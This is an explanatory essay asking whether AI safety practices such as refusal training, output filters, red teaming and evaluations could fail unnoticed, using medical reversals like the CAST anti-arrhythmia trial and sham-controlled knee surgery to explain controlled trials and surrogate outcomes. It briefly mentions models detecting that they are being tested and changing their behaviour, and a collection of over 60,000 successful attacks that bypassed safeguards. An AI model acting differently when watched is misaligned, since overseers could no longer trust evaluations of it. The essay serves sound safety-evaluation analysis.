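# Could widely adopted AI safety practices be ineffective without anyone noticing?

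## What it means for a safety practice to work

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety practice is anything a developer or user of an AI system does to reduce harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or requiring a person to approve an action before the system takes it. Large developers now use several of these practices at once. Some might do nothing, or even cause harm, without anyone noticing, as has happened in medicine. Doctors gave heart-attack survivors two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed their irregular heartbeats, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) found that the drugs made survival worse.

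How well a practice works, or its efficacy, is the difference it makes to the outcome its users want to change, compared with not using it. Only one side of this comparison can ever be observed, because nobody can watch the same patient both take a drug and go without it, or the same week of conversations pass through a chatbot both with and without a safeguard. The easiest substitute for the missing side is how things were before the practice began, but it is a poor one.

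Take an invented case. A company counts the harmful answers its chatbot gives and finds 80 per million conversations in the first week of March. It installs a filter, a separate system that blocks harmful text. In the first week of April the count is 20 per million, and the company announces that the filter has removed three quarters of the harm. Now suppose that it had left the filter off for half of April's conversations, picked by lot, and had counted 22 per million there. The fall then splits into two parts:

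before − after = (before − without filter) + (without filter − with filter)

80 − 20 = (80 − 22) + (22 − 20) = 58 + 2

Even without the filter, there would have been 58 fewer harmful answers per million. The filter itself prevented 2 per million, a cut of about 9%, while the company announced a cut of 75%.

Several things could have produced the 58. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), the ICH guideline shared by drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, lists the usual causes of improvement in patients: the illness runs its course, patients and doctors report an improvement because they expect one, or some other treatment helps. Each has a counterpart here. Users may have lost interest in a trick for getting round the chatbot's refusals. The staff who label answers as harmful may have grown more lenient once they knew a filter was running.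 The company may have updated the model in the same month. Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. If weekly counts vary between 20 and 80 around a steady average of 50, a company that acts only after a count of 80 will nearly always see a fall, whatever it does.

The same fall from 80 to 20 fits a very good filter and a harmful one:

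| April rate with the filter off | April rate with the filter on | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | Cut harmful answers by two thirds |
| 22 | 20 | Cut harmful answers by 9% |
| 15 | 20 | Raised harmful answers by a third |

An effective filter can also look like a failure. If the rate rises from 20 to 30 in a month when it would have reached 60 without the filter, the filter has halved the harm.

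### How a trial supplies the missing half

A control group is a set of comparable cases that do not get the practice, and it shows what would have happened without it. ICH recommends drawing the control group from the same population as the treated group and following both over the same period, because past patients can substitute for a control group only when the course of an illness is predictable. In many drug trials, everyone gets the standard treatment, including the control group, and only the new drug varies. AI trials would presumably have to work the same way, since few developers would remove every safeguard from a model to learn what one of them adds.

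Comparing two safety practices with each other may not show whether either works. If an old and a new method of safety training leave a model equally hard to misuse, both may work or neither may. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in its rule on evidence that a drug works. When two drugs produce similar results, FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) asks investigators to explain why the drugs should be considered effective, for instance by citing earlier trials of the older drug against a placebo. The rule also does not accept uncontrolled studies as the sole basis for a claim that a drug works.

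How teams are assigned to groups also matters. If product teams could choose whether to switch on the filter, the careful teams would probably choose it, and their products would show less harm for reasons unrelated to filtering. Assigning teams at random removes any systematic difference between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure. A test that randomly assigns participants either to receive the practice or to serve as controls is called a randomised controlled trial.

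Blinding keeps participants, or the people who assess them, from knowing who got the real treatment. Patients who know they are on the drug may report feeling better because they expect to, and observers may look harder for improvement in them. To blind a trial, investigators usually need something that looks like the treatment. For a drug, this is a placebo, an identical-looking pill without the active ingredient. For an operation, it is a sham control, in which the surgeon makes the skin incisions but leaves out the operation itself. For a filter on an AI model's answers, it might be a sham filter that delays each answer by the same fraction of a second as the real one but blocks nothing.

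AI complicates testing because the system may be able to tell that it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can change how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A trial must also measure the right outcome. A surrogate outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, as heart rhythm stood in for survival. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under study, a "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated one has data showing that a change in it predicts a specific benefit to patients. Regulators can approve a drug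 for a serious disease on a reasonably likely surrogate, but they have then required further trials to confirm the benefit. The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses on a test is also a surrogate, in this case for harm to people.

### Four situations

A safety practice may have been shown to work, may never have been tested, may have been tested and found ineffective, or may have worked until conditions changed. People who argue about whether a practice "works" often confuse these cases.

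A practice has been shown to work only if a controlled comparison found a difference in the outcome that matters, or if its effect is too plain to require one. General anaesthetics are the FDA's example of a self-evident effect. The cancer drug dostarlimab may be a more recent example. In a small trial without randomisation, all of the first 12 patients with a certain kind of rectal cancer had a complete response by every conventional measure. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* uses the case to discuss when results might be striking enough to make randomisation unnecessary, but notes that treatment effects in medicine are often modest, which is when randomised trials are most useful.

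A practice that nobody has tested may work very well. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warn against treating a trial without a significant result as proof that a treatment fails. A trial that is too small adds little evidence either way. If harmful answers occur 20 times per million conversations and a company tries a filter on 100,000 conversations, with another 100,000 as controls, it can expect two harmful answers among the controls. If the filter halves the rate, the company can expect one among the filtered conversations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

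A disappointing result is therefore not enough to call a practice "tested and found ineffective". The usual significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour, as Halsey (2025) tells biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. One remedy is an equivalence test, in which researchers name the smallest difference they would care about and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* argues that confusing a lack of evidence for an effect with evidence of no effect has held back research on short counselling sessions for drinkers. A string of null results there left it unclear whether the counselling failed or the trials were inconclusive.

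Compression stockings after a stroke are a fairly clear case of a practice that failed its test. National guidelines recommended them to prevent clots in the deep veins, though there had been almost no trials in stroke patients. When investigators randomised about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with thigh-length stockings developed a clot, against 10.5% of those without. Adverse events affected 5% of those with stockings and 1% of those without. A rough calculation from those counts suggests that stockings could prevent clots in at most about three patients in a hundred, while causing adverse events in about four more. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, class this as a medical reversal, meaning that a trial finds an established practice no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

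Not every reversal on their list is as firm. The list also includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial with 160,921 participants. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the group invited for screening, with a margin of error from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. Because this result did not establish a benefit but did not rule one out, screening is closer to the untested practices than to the stockings by the standard Halsey describes.

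Finally, a practice can pass a good trial and later stop working because conditions have changed. Unfavourable findings can also become outdated. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that the evidence against the drug came from patients with recent heart attacks, more than a third of whom had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. They argue that it may not hold for stable, well-treated patients today, though they call the newer evidence too weak to change practice. In AI, conditions change much faster. Developers train models against known attacks, and attackers devise new ones. A test that once separated safe models from unsafe ones stops doing so when nearly every model scores close to the top. Any finding that an AI practice works is therefore about particular models and attacks at the time of testing.

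### The AI practices and what each should prevent

Seven practices carry most of the weight in current AI safety work, and Bengio and colleagues describe all of them.

After a model has learned from its initial data, safety training rewards it for responses that human raters approve of and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The purpose is to stop the model from helping with crimes or weapons and from misbehaving on its own. Filters outside the model check what users send and what the model returns, and block harmful content so that a request that gets past the model's refusals still does no damage.

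Human approval, often called "human in the loop", means that a person must approve the system's decision before it takes effect. Deployers use it where a wrong decision could hurt someone, as in finance, healthcare or policing, and where an AI agent (a system that acts with limited supervision) could do something damaging before anyone steps in.

In red teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can fix its weaknesses before outsiders exploit them. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. They are meant to keep a developer from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model. Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model for signs of problems, such as deception, that its behaviour might not reveal.

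A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which tests and safeguards apply at each level of risk. Under a typical rule, the developer must tighten security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. The frameworks mostly address catastrophic harm from weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act beyond anyone's control.

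Unlike the other practices, red teaming, evaluations and interpretability produce information, which reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. A test of whether they work therefore has to measure harm, just as the breast-screening trial measured whether fewer women died rather than how many tumours the X-rays found. A red team that finds 200 weaknesses has shown only that it can find them. Its efficacy depends on what the developer then repairs or declines to release, and on whether less harm results than would have without the red team. Safety frameworks reduce harm even less directly, since they work only through the tests and safeguards they require.

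### What "without anyone noticing" requires

A safety practice can fail unnoticed only if it is widely used, people believe it works, and ordinary use doesn't reveal the failure. Some AI safety practices are much more widely used than others. Bengio and colleagues call training against attacks almost universal on the most advanced models, and describe monitoring and filtering as widespread. They count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Interpretability had seen little use in production systems when they wrote, so its failure would matter less so far. Belief is harder to document, but companies and governments base release decisions partly on evaluations, so they presumably think the tests are informative.

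The hardest condition to meet is that ordinary use doesn't reveal the failure. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues argue in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* that people can judge a treatment most confidently without a trial when its effect is quick and is large compared with the expected course of the illness. Failure should therefore be hardest to notice when the bad outcome is uncommon or slow to appear. A doctor who put stockings on every stroke patient would have seen nine in ten avoid a clot and could have credited the stockings, but about nine in ten would have avoided one without them.

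A company's filter logs show which messages the filter blocked, but not what the senders would have done with an answer or whether they got one elsewhere. A harmful answer that gets past the filter may go unnoticed until someone acts on it, and perhaps even after that. Similarly, when a red team finds no problems, there may have been few to find, or the team may have had too little time or access to find them.

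Some AI failures are easy to notice. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's own rules. These attacks show that the safeguards can be bypassed, but the safeguards could still be stopping most attempts, or hardly any that matter. To find out which, someone would have to know how much harm the same models do with the safeguards off.

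## How controlled trials overturned standard medical treatments

In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. They knew how many of these patients died, but not how many would have died without the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) provided that figure and showed that the treatment, though well reasoned, was killing people.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

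Doctors had good reasons for the treatment. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle, and many survivors have extra beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These survivors are more likely than others to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that an extra beat can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. If extra beats led to sudden death, a drug that removed them should save lives.

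Hospitals introduced continuous heart monitoring in the late 1960s, and doctors began treating the extra beats they saw. They did so for two decades without trial evidence, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes in community and hospital-based participants*. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine changed the heartbeat by acting on the channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells, which affects the electrical signals that make the heart contract. Doctors could use a portable recorder to confirm that the extra beats had gone.

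CAST's investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. In a run-in phase before the main trial, the investigators gave each patient the drugs to see whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo.

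The run-in biased the trial in the drugs' favour because it excluded patients whose heartbeat had not improved. Doctors would have called the treatment a success in every patient who went on to take a drug. The organisers apparently did not expect harm. Gøtzsche, Smith and Rennie write that the original design was one-sided, meaning that it allowed for the drugs to help or make no difference, but not to make things worse.

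After patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part and continued with moricizine alone. They published interim death counts in *Preliminary report* (1989) and final ones in 1991:

| Deaths from any cause | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Interim count, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final count, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

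In the final figures, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors prescribed them to prevent. More patients on the drugs than on placebo also died of shock after a new heart attack. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths.

A doctor treating patients one at a time would have seen little of this. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal problems were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, and the surviving patients' heart recordings would have looked excellent. Among 20 such patients, a doctor could expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and one or none without them. Heart-attack survivors sometimes die even when treated well, so one more death would have looked like bad luck.

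Gøtzsche, Smith and Rennie estimated that anti-arrhythmic drugs caused about 50,000 deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use in the late 1980s. Any such estimate has to extrapolate from trial patients to a much larger and more varied group, so it is far less certain than the counts in the table.

### Drugs approved without proof that they worked

Encainide and flecainide at least had a measured effect on the heartbeat. A generation earlier, American companies could usually market a drug without showing that it worked, because a 1938 law required evidence only that a new drug was safe. In October 1962, amid the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world, Congress required companies to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled investigations. The new law also authorised the FDA to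 review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* gives the results of that review. The agency contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, whose thirty panels of six experts rated about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses between 1966 and 1969. The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed and rated 40% of the uses as less than "effective". The FDA then worked through the recommendations, analysing further data, designing new trials where necessary and fighting some companies in court. By 1984 it had nearly finished and had judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

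The 12% figure says more about how many claims companies made than about how many drugs were useless. The average formulation had almost five approved uses, and it needed a good rating on every one to count among the 12%. If 60% of uses pass, and the passes are spread at random, the expected share of drugs with a clean sheet is small:

16,000 uses ÷ 3,400 formulations ≈ 4.7 uses each

0.6 multiplied by itself 4.7 times (0.6^4.7) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

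The final figure of about a third is therefore a better guide to how many drugs had no demonstrated use at all.

Even so, "ineffective" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. The panels mostly judged data that companies had already submitted, rather than new trials. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* defines the formal category as "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness", and a drug could be placed there because it had failed a good trial or because nobody had ever run one. The review found that the makers of hundreds of drugs, some of which doctors had prescribed for two decades or more, could not show that the drugs worked, but it did not establish how many would have failed a trial like CAST.

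The work is not quite complete. The FDA issued a final decision on one group of drugs in April 2022, and it lists several proceedings that remain open. The drugs in those open proceedings may stay on sale in the meantime.

### An operation compared with an imitation of it

When patients feel better after an operation, they and their surgeons naturally credit the operation. The Finnish Degenerative Meniscal Lesion Study (FIDELITY) tested that belief for one of the most common orthopaedic operations by comparing it with sham surgery.

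In arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, a surgeon passes a camera and instruments through small cuts in the knee and trims away the torn part of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage. More than 465,000 Americans have the operation each year, according to one estimate in the survey by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. Surgeons at five Finnish clinics enrolled 146 patients in the FIDELITY trial between 2007 and 2012, according to the trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments*. The patients were 35 to 65 years old, had a tear caused by wear rather than injury, and had not improved with conventional treatment. The investigators excluded people with knee arthritis, symptoms that began with an injury, or a knee that had locked and would not straighten.

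All patients had a real arthroscopy to confirm the tear, then were randomly assigned to have it trimmed or to have a sham procedure in which the surgeon simulated the trimming. According to *Bravery (and Humility) is Needed to do Proper Medical Science*, in the newsletter Sensible Medicine, the surgeon asked for all the instruments, moved the knee about, pressed a motorised shaver without its blade against the kneecap from outside, and ran the suction. Sham patients stayed in the operating room for as long as the real procedure would have taken. Afterwards, patients could not tell which group they were in.

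*Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy versus Sham Surgery for a Degenerative Meniscal Tear* (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2013) reported that both groups were much better a year later. On a knee score from 0 to 100, patients had improved by an average of 21.7 points after surgery and 23.3 points after the sham. Pain after exercise, on a 10-point scale, had fallen by 3.1 points after surgery and 3.3 points after the sham. A surgeon who had operated on all 146 patients would have seen most of them recover and had no reason to doubt the operation.

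The trial was small but large enough to answer its main question. On the 100-point knee score, the margin of error ran from 7.2 points in favour of the sham to 4.0 points in favour of surgery, so the data count against surgery having an advantage of more than about four points. This is much closer to evidence that the operation does not work than to a lack of evidence that it does.

The ten-year results, published in April 2026, were slightly worse for surgery. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports that the surgery group scored lower on both knee measures, by 9.4 and 5.1 points, and had a little more pain. Osteoarthritis had progressed in 81% of the surgery group and 70% of the sham group. A further operation, either a knee replacement or a realignment of the shin bone, had been performed on 12% of the surgery group and 4% of the sham group, or roughly eight people and three.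 The difference in further operations is a reason to suspect that the surgery does harm, but a few patients either way would change those percentages considerably.

Surgeons objected mainly that newspapers had applied the result too broadly. In its reply, the British Association for Surgery of the Knee (BASK, 2026) agreed that surgeons should not offer the operation as a first treatment for tears caused by wear, and pointed out that it had taken this position since at least 2019. It said the trial does not apply to people who tear a meniscus in a fall or at sport, people with a locked knee, or people whose surgeon stitches the torn tissue back together instead of removing it. BASK also asked whether the participants had been unlikely to benefit from the start, since between 67% and 80% of them had visible cartilage damage during the arthroscopy, although their X-rays showed no arthritis.

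That criticism may count against the operation as much as against the trial. If most middle-aged patients with clean X-rays and a worn meniscus also have damaged cartilage, surgeons ordinarily operate on such patients too. The limits BASK sets on the result are harder to dismiss. Teppo Järvinen, one of the trial's investigators, disputes some of them in an interview, *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery and May Worsen Longterm Outcomes* (2026). He cites two randomised trials in which younger patients with more sudden tears did no better after surgery than after structured exercise. Because those trials compared surgery with exercise and not with sham surgery, they suggest that such patients do not need surgery, but they do not show that it has no effect. FIDELITY's surgeons did not stitch any tears, so the trial did not test whether stitching works.

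### When the surrounding care changes

Early trials suggested that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and reduce its workload, cut deaths after a heart attack by 23%, according to TribeMD's *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction without reduced ejection fraction* (2025). Doctors relied on these trials, and the drugs became a standard part of treatment. Since then, hospitals have learned to reopen the blocked artery quickly, and patients now take statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs. Borja Ibáñez, who led the largest of the recent trials, told the European Society of Cardiology (2025) that the evidence for beta-blockers predated these changes and needed re-examination.

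*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pools that trial with four others. It covers 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally, with the left ventricle pushing out at least half of its blood with each beat. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those assigned to go without. The margin of error ran from a 13% reduction in the rate of these events to a 7% increase.

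The pooled trials were also large enough to check the old estimate. Of the 8,970 patients not given beta-blockers, 326 died. If the drugs still cut deaths by 23%, about 247 of the 8,831 patients taking them would have died, but 335 did. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, which could have influenced how they reported symptoms but is unlikely to have affected whether they died.

The individual trials do not all agree. In Ibáñez's trial, REBOOT, 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy did about equally well with and without beta-blockers. *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* (Chapman, 2025) reported that a merged trial in Denmark and Norway, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, favoured the drugs. In that trial, 14.2% of patients taking them died or had a major cardiovascular event, against 16.3% of the others. Both trials included some patients with mildly weakened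 hearts, and HealthDay (2025) reported that a separate analysis found a benefit for that group. That benefit can explain only part of the disagreement, since about 85% of the BETAMI-DANBLOCK patients had normal heart function. The pooled analysis included those patients and still found no clear benefit. Beta-blockers remain a foundation of treatment for patients with badly weakened hearts, and nobody is proposing to withdraw them from that group.

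Better care is a plausible reason for the lost benefit. If doctors reopen the artery within hours, less heart muscle dies, and a drug that protects damaged hearts helps less. But no one can rerun the old trials with modern patients and old-fashioned care, so this remains an inference. Alternatively, the early trials may have mixed patients with weak and healthy hearts, and only those with weak hearts benefited. In that case the drugs never helped patients with normal heart function, but this couldn't be seen in the average result for all patients.

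### How often trials overturn established practice

CAST and FIDELITY are famous because their results were striking, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Herrera-Perez and colleagues attempted a count. They went through every original article in two leading medical journals from 2003 to 2017 and in a third from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices, which left the trials of established ones:

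3,017 − 1,373 = 1,644 trials of established practices

396 reversals ÷ 1,644 ≈ 24%

They had first marked 415 trials as reversals, then dropped 19 because systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, contradicted them.

The failure rate of about a quarter among tested practices may not hold for medicine as a whole, because researchers do not pick practices at random. They tend to test those that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer to publish surprising results. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 50 are useless, and that researchers test the 100 most doubtful ones. If those 100 include 24 of the useless practices, the published failure rate will be 24%, while the true rate is 5%. The true rate could also be higher than the published one if the worst practices are those that everyone takes for granted and so nobody tests.

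*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier review of a single journal from 2001 to 2010, in which 40% of the articles that re-examined an established practice found evidence for abandoning it. The rate was 24% with a different journal, period and reviewers, so neither figure can be a fixed rate for medicine as a whole.

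"Reversal" also covers several kinds of result. Some entries on the list come from trials that compared two active treatments. In one, patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver survived a median of 14.7 months when doctors gave chemotherapy through the liver's artery and 14.8 months when they gave it through a vein. The more elaborate method had no advantage, but this does not mean chemotherapy was useless. Other trials were very small. A verdict against the sleeping pill zopiclone rests on 16 older adults who took it and 12 who took a placebo, too few to rule out a useful effect.

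The list also counts trials rather than separate practices, so coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart appears twice. "Established" could mean that a guideline recommended a practice or merely that some doctors used it outside trials, so not every entry was in widespread use. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, or 53%. Reviews were inconclusive for another 28%, and the researchers found no reviews for the rest.

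The other 76% of trials include both positive and inconclusive results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues grouped the two together, so their totals don't show how many established practices the trials supported.

The survey does establish that failures occur throughout medicine and in many types of practice, including drugs, devices and hospital routines. Some of the failed practices harmed patients. One automated chest-compression device was supposed to avoid the fatigue that makes rescuers push less deeply over time. When paramedics used it on people whose hearts had stopped, 3.1% of patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% after compressions by hand.

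One reversal is especially relevant to AI evaluations and red teaming because the practice produced information rather than treatment. Since the 1970s, doctors had threaded catheters into the pulmonary artery of patients with severe heart failure to measure pressures and blood flow and adjust treatment accordingly. In a trial with 413 patients, those with the catheter spent an average of 133 days alive and out of hospital over six months, compared with 135 for those assessed without it. Adverse events affected 21.9% of the catheter group and 11.5% of the others. The measurements may have been accurate, but having them did not help patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

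### Reading too much into a trial

Doctors can also apply a trial's findings too broadly. Karakasis and colleagues criticize doctors for extending CAST's warning from heart-attack survivors to patients with other diseases of the heart muscle without direct evidence. Hormone therapy after menopause is a larger example, and it is again in dispute.

In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin. Many expected it to protect them from heart disease and dementia as well as relieve symptoms such as hot flushes, according to *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025). Observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not, had encouraged that belief. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested it by randomly assigning 16,608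 women aged 50 to 79 to the combined hormones or a placebo.

The investigators stopped this trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the risks outweighed the benefits. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) gives the differences for every 10,000 women treated for a year:

| More cases on hormones | Fewer cases on hormones |
|---|---|
| 7 coronary heart disease events | 6 colorectal cancers |
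| 8 strokes | 5 hip fractures |
| 8 blood clots in the lungs | |
| 8 invasive breast cancers | |

Total deaths were about the same in both groups. The investigators had set out to test whether this treatment prevented heart disease, and they concluded that women should not start or continue it for that purpose.

Many people took the result to apply to all hormone therapy. Prescriptions fell sharply for women of all ages, including younger women who wanted relief from symptoms. From 2003 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to all oestrogen products, including low-dose vaginal creams that the trial had not tested.

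The women in the trial were 63 on average, while women who seek treatment for hot flushes are usually between 45 and 55. In *The Women's Health Initiative Randomized Trials and Clinical Practice* (2024), Manson, Crandall and other investigators from the programme argue that the evidence does not support taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. They consider the treatment appropriate for women under 60 who have bothersome symptoms and no medical reason to avoid it. A further analysis in 2025 found no increase in heart problems among women in their fifties who took the hormones, an increase among those in their seventies, and unclear results for those in their sixties.

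On 10 November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy. Products that act on the whole body still carry warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer elsewhere on the label, and only the dementia warning disappears altogether (FDA, 2025). Those containing only oestrogen also keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining (FDA, 2025). The agency approved the first six revised labels in February 2026 and three more on 30 October, as EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reported.

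The correction could itself go too far. When the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced it, he cited figures suggesting that hormone therapy reduces heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. JoAnn Manson, one of the trial's investigators, supported removing the boxed warning but told Perrone that the evidence for these benefits was less conclusive than Makary had described. Critics also objected that the FDA had not convened its standing advisory committee. It had instead met with invited experts, most of whom already favoured the treatment.

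The Women's Health Initiative's *News from the WHI Study* (2025) took no position on the boxed warning but noted that no similarly large trial had appeared since 2002 to change the overall balance of risks and benefits. It reported that combined hormones raise the risk of breast cancer at any age, and that longer use raises it more. It also noted that the WHI trials used tablets, and that no large randomised trial has tested hormones delivered through the skin or the vagina. The three products whose labels the FDA revised in October 2026 are all skin patches, so no large trial of patches supported either the original warning or its removal.

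## Why medicine took so long to find out

CAST's investigators began enrolling patients in 1987 and had results for encainide and flecainide by April 1989. Doctors had been suppressing extra heartbeats for two decades by then, so most of the delay came before the trial began. Preparing for the trial also took years. A 500-patient pilot study began in 1982, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the American heart institute that sponsored the trial.

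Doctors often use a practice for years before a trial overturns it. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, examined 64 cancer-care practices that randomised trials had overturned. Doctors had used half of them for at least nine years before the trial, and one for fifty.

### Proof that the heartbeat improved

To satisfy the 1962 law, the makers of encainide and flecainide showed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, an effect that heart recordings can reveal within days. Detecting a difference in deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months, so companies had good reason to prefer the recordings.

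The FDA had to agree that the recordings were enough evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how that happened, without checking it. The agency and the companies organised a conference to decide what evidence the drugs needed. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had support from several drug companies, and most of the speakers favoured using extra beats as the measure. Several FDA members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients, but the agency accepted the measure anyway. The conference left the impression that the experts agreed, but Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them.

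When CAST's results came out, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Maloney, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, still had to tell his colleagues that fewer extra heartbeats did not mean a drug was effective.

### What one doctor could see

Suppose a cardiologist gives one of the drugs to 30 heart-attack survivors and follows them for ten months, the average in CAST. At the trial's final death rates, the expected number of deaths is:

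30 × 8.3% ≈ 2.5 with the drugs

30 × 3.5% ≈ 1 without them

The cardiologist sees only the first of these numbers, and chance moves it around a good deal:

| Among 30 patients over ten months | With the drugs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no deaths or one | 27% | 72% |
| Chance of three or more deaths | 46% | 9% |

More than a quarter of the doctors who prescribed the drugs would have seen at most one death. About one in twelve of those who prescribed nothing would have seen three or more. A careful doctor might have compared 30 treated patients with 30 similar untreated ones, but in about three out of ten such comparisons, the treated group would have had no more deaths than the untreated group.

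By the standard formula, a trial needs about 370 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in CAST. The benefit that doctors hoped for would have been much harder to detect. If a drug cut deaths by a quarter, from 3.5% to 2.6%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for the same chance of detecting it.

### Nine deaths against one

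Few cardiologists around 1980 saw the need for trials of that size. John Hampton of Nottingham didn't see it either, as he admits in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments. In 1980 his group tested lorcainide, a drug of the same type as encainide and flecainide, in patients who had just had a heart attack. They wanted to know whether it suppressed dangerous-looking rhythms, and calculated that about 100 patients would be enough to detect a 25% reduction. They randomly assigned each patient to lorcainide or a placebo within an hour of admission. The people who analysed the heart recordings did not know which treatment each patient had received.

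Lorcainide suppressed the rhythms. Nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo.

The investigators were not very worried. Ten deaths among 95 patients was about the rate they had expected, they could see no pattern in the causes, and they were used to confusing results from small trials. They had also not named death in advance as an outcome. Under the rules, they were supposed to treat any unplanned finding as an idea for further research, so they felt entitled to attribute the deaths to chance. Hampton took such rules seriously, and in 1983 he argued in print that doctors should have to base their practice on controlled trials.

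Chance was a weaker explanation than it seemed. If ten deaths fall at random into two equal groups, a split at least as uneven as nine to one should happen about 2% of the time:

2 × (10 + 1) ÷ 2^10 = 22 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 2%

Still, the ordinary total suggests that the placebo group was lucky. At a death rate of 10%, each group should have had about five deaths, so even if lorcainide was harmful, it probably did not multiply the risk by nine. The rule about unplanned findings exists because a trial that records twenty outcomes will often show an odd result in one of them. In this case, the investigators followed the rule and set aside the deaths, which were the most important outcome.

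*The Lancet* immediately rejected the lorcainide paper, as did two or three cardiology journals. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and Hampton's group moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots, then the exciting subject in cardiology. They forgot about the study until someone remembered it in 1993. The leading journals rejected it again, and the investigators found one that would take it only after they added "publication bias" to the title. *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival* (Cowley, Skene and colleagues, 1993) reported the deaths four years after CAST's first results. The investigators wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead", in a passage quoted in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

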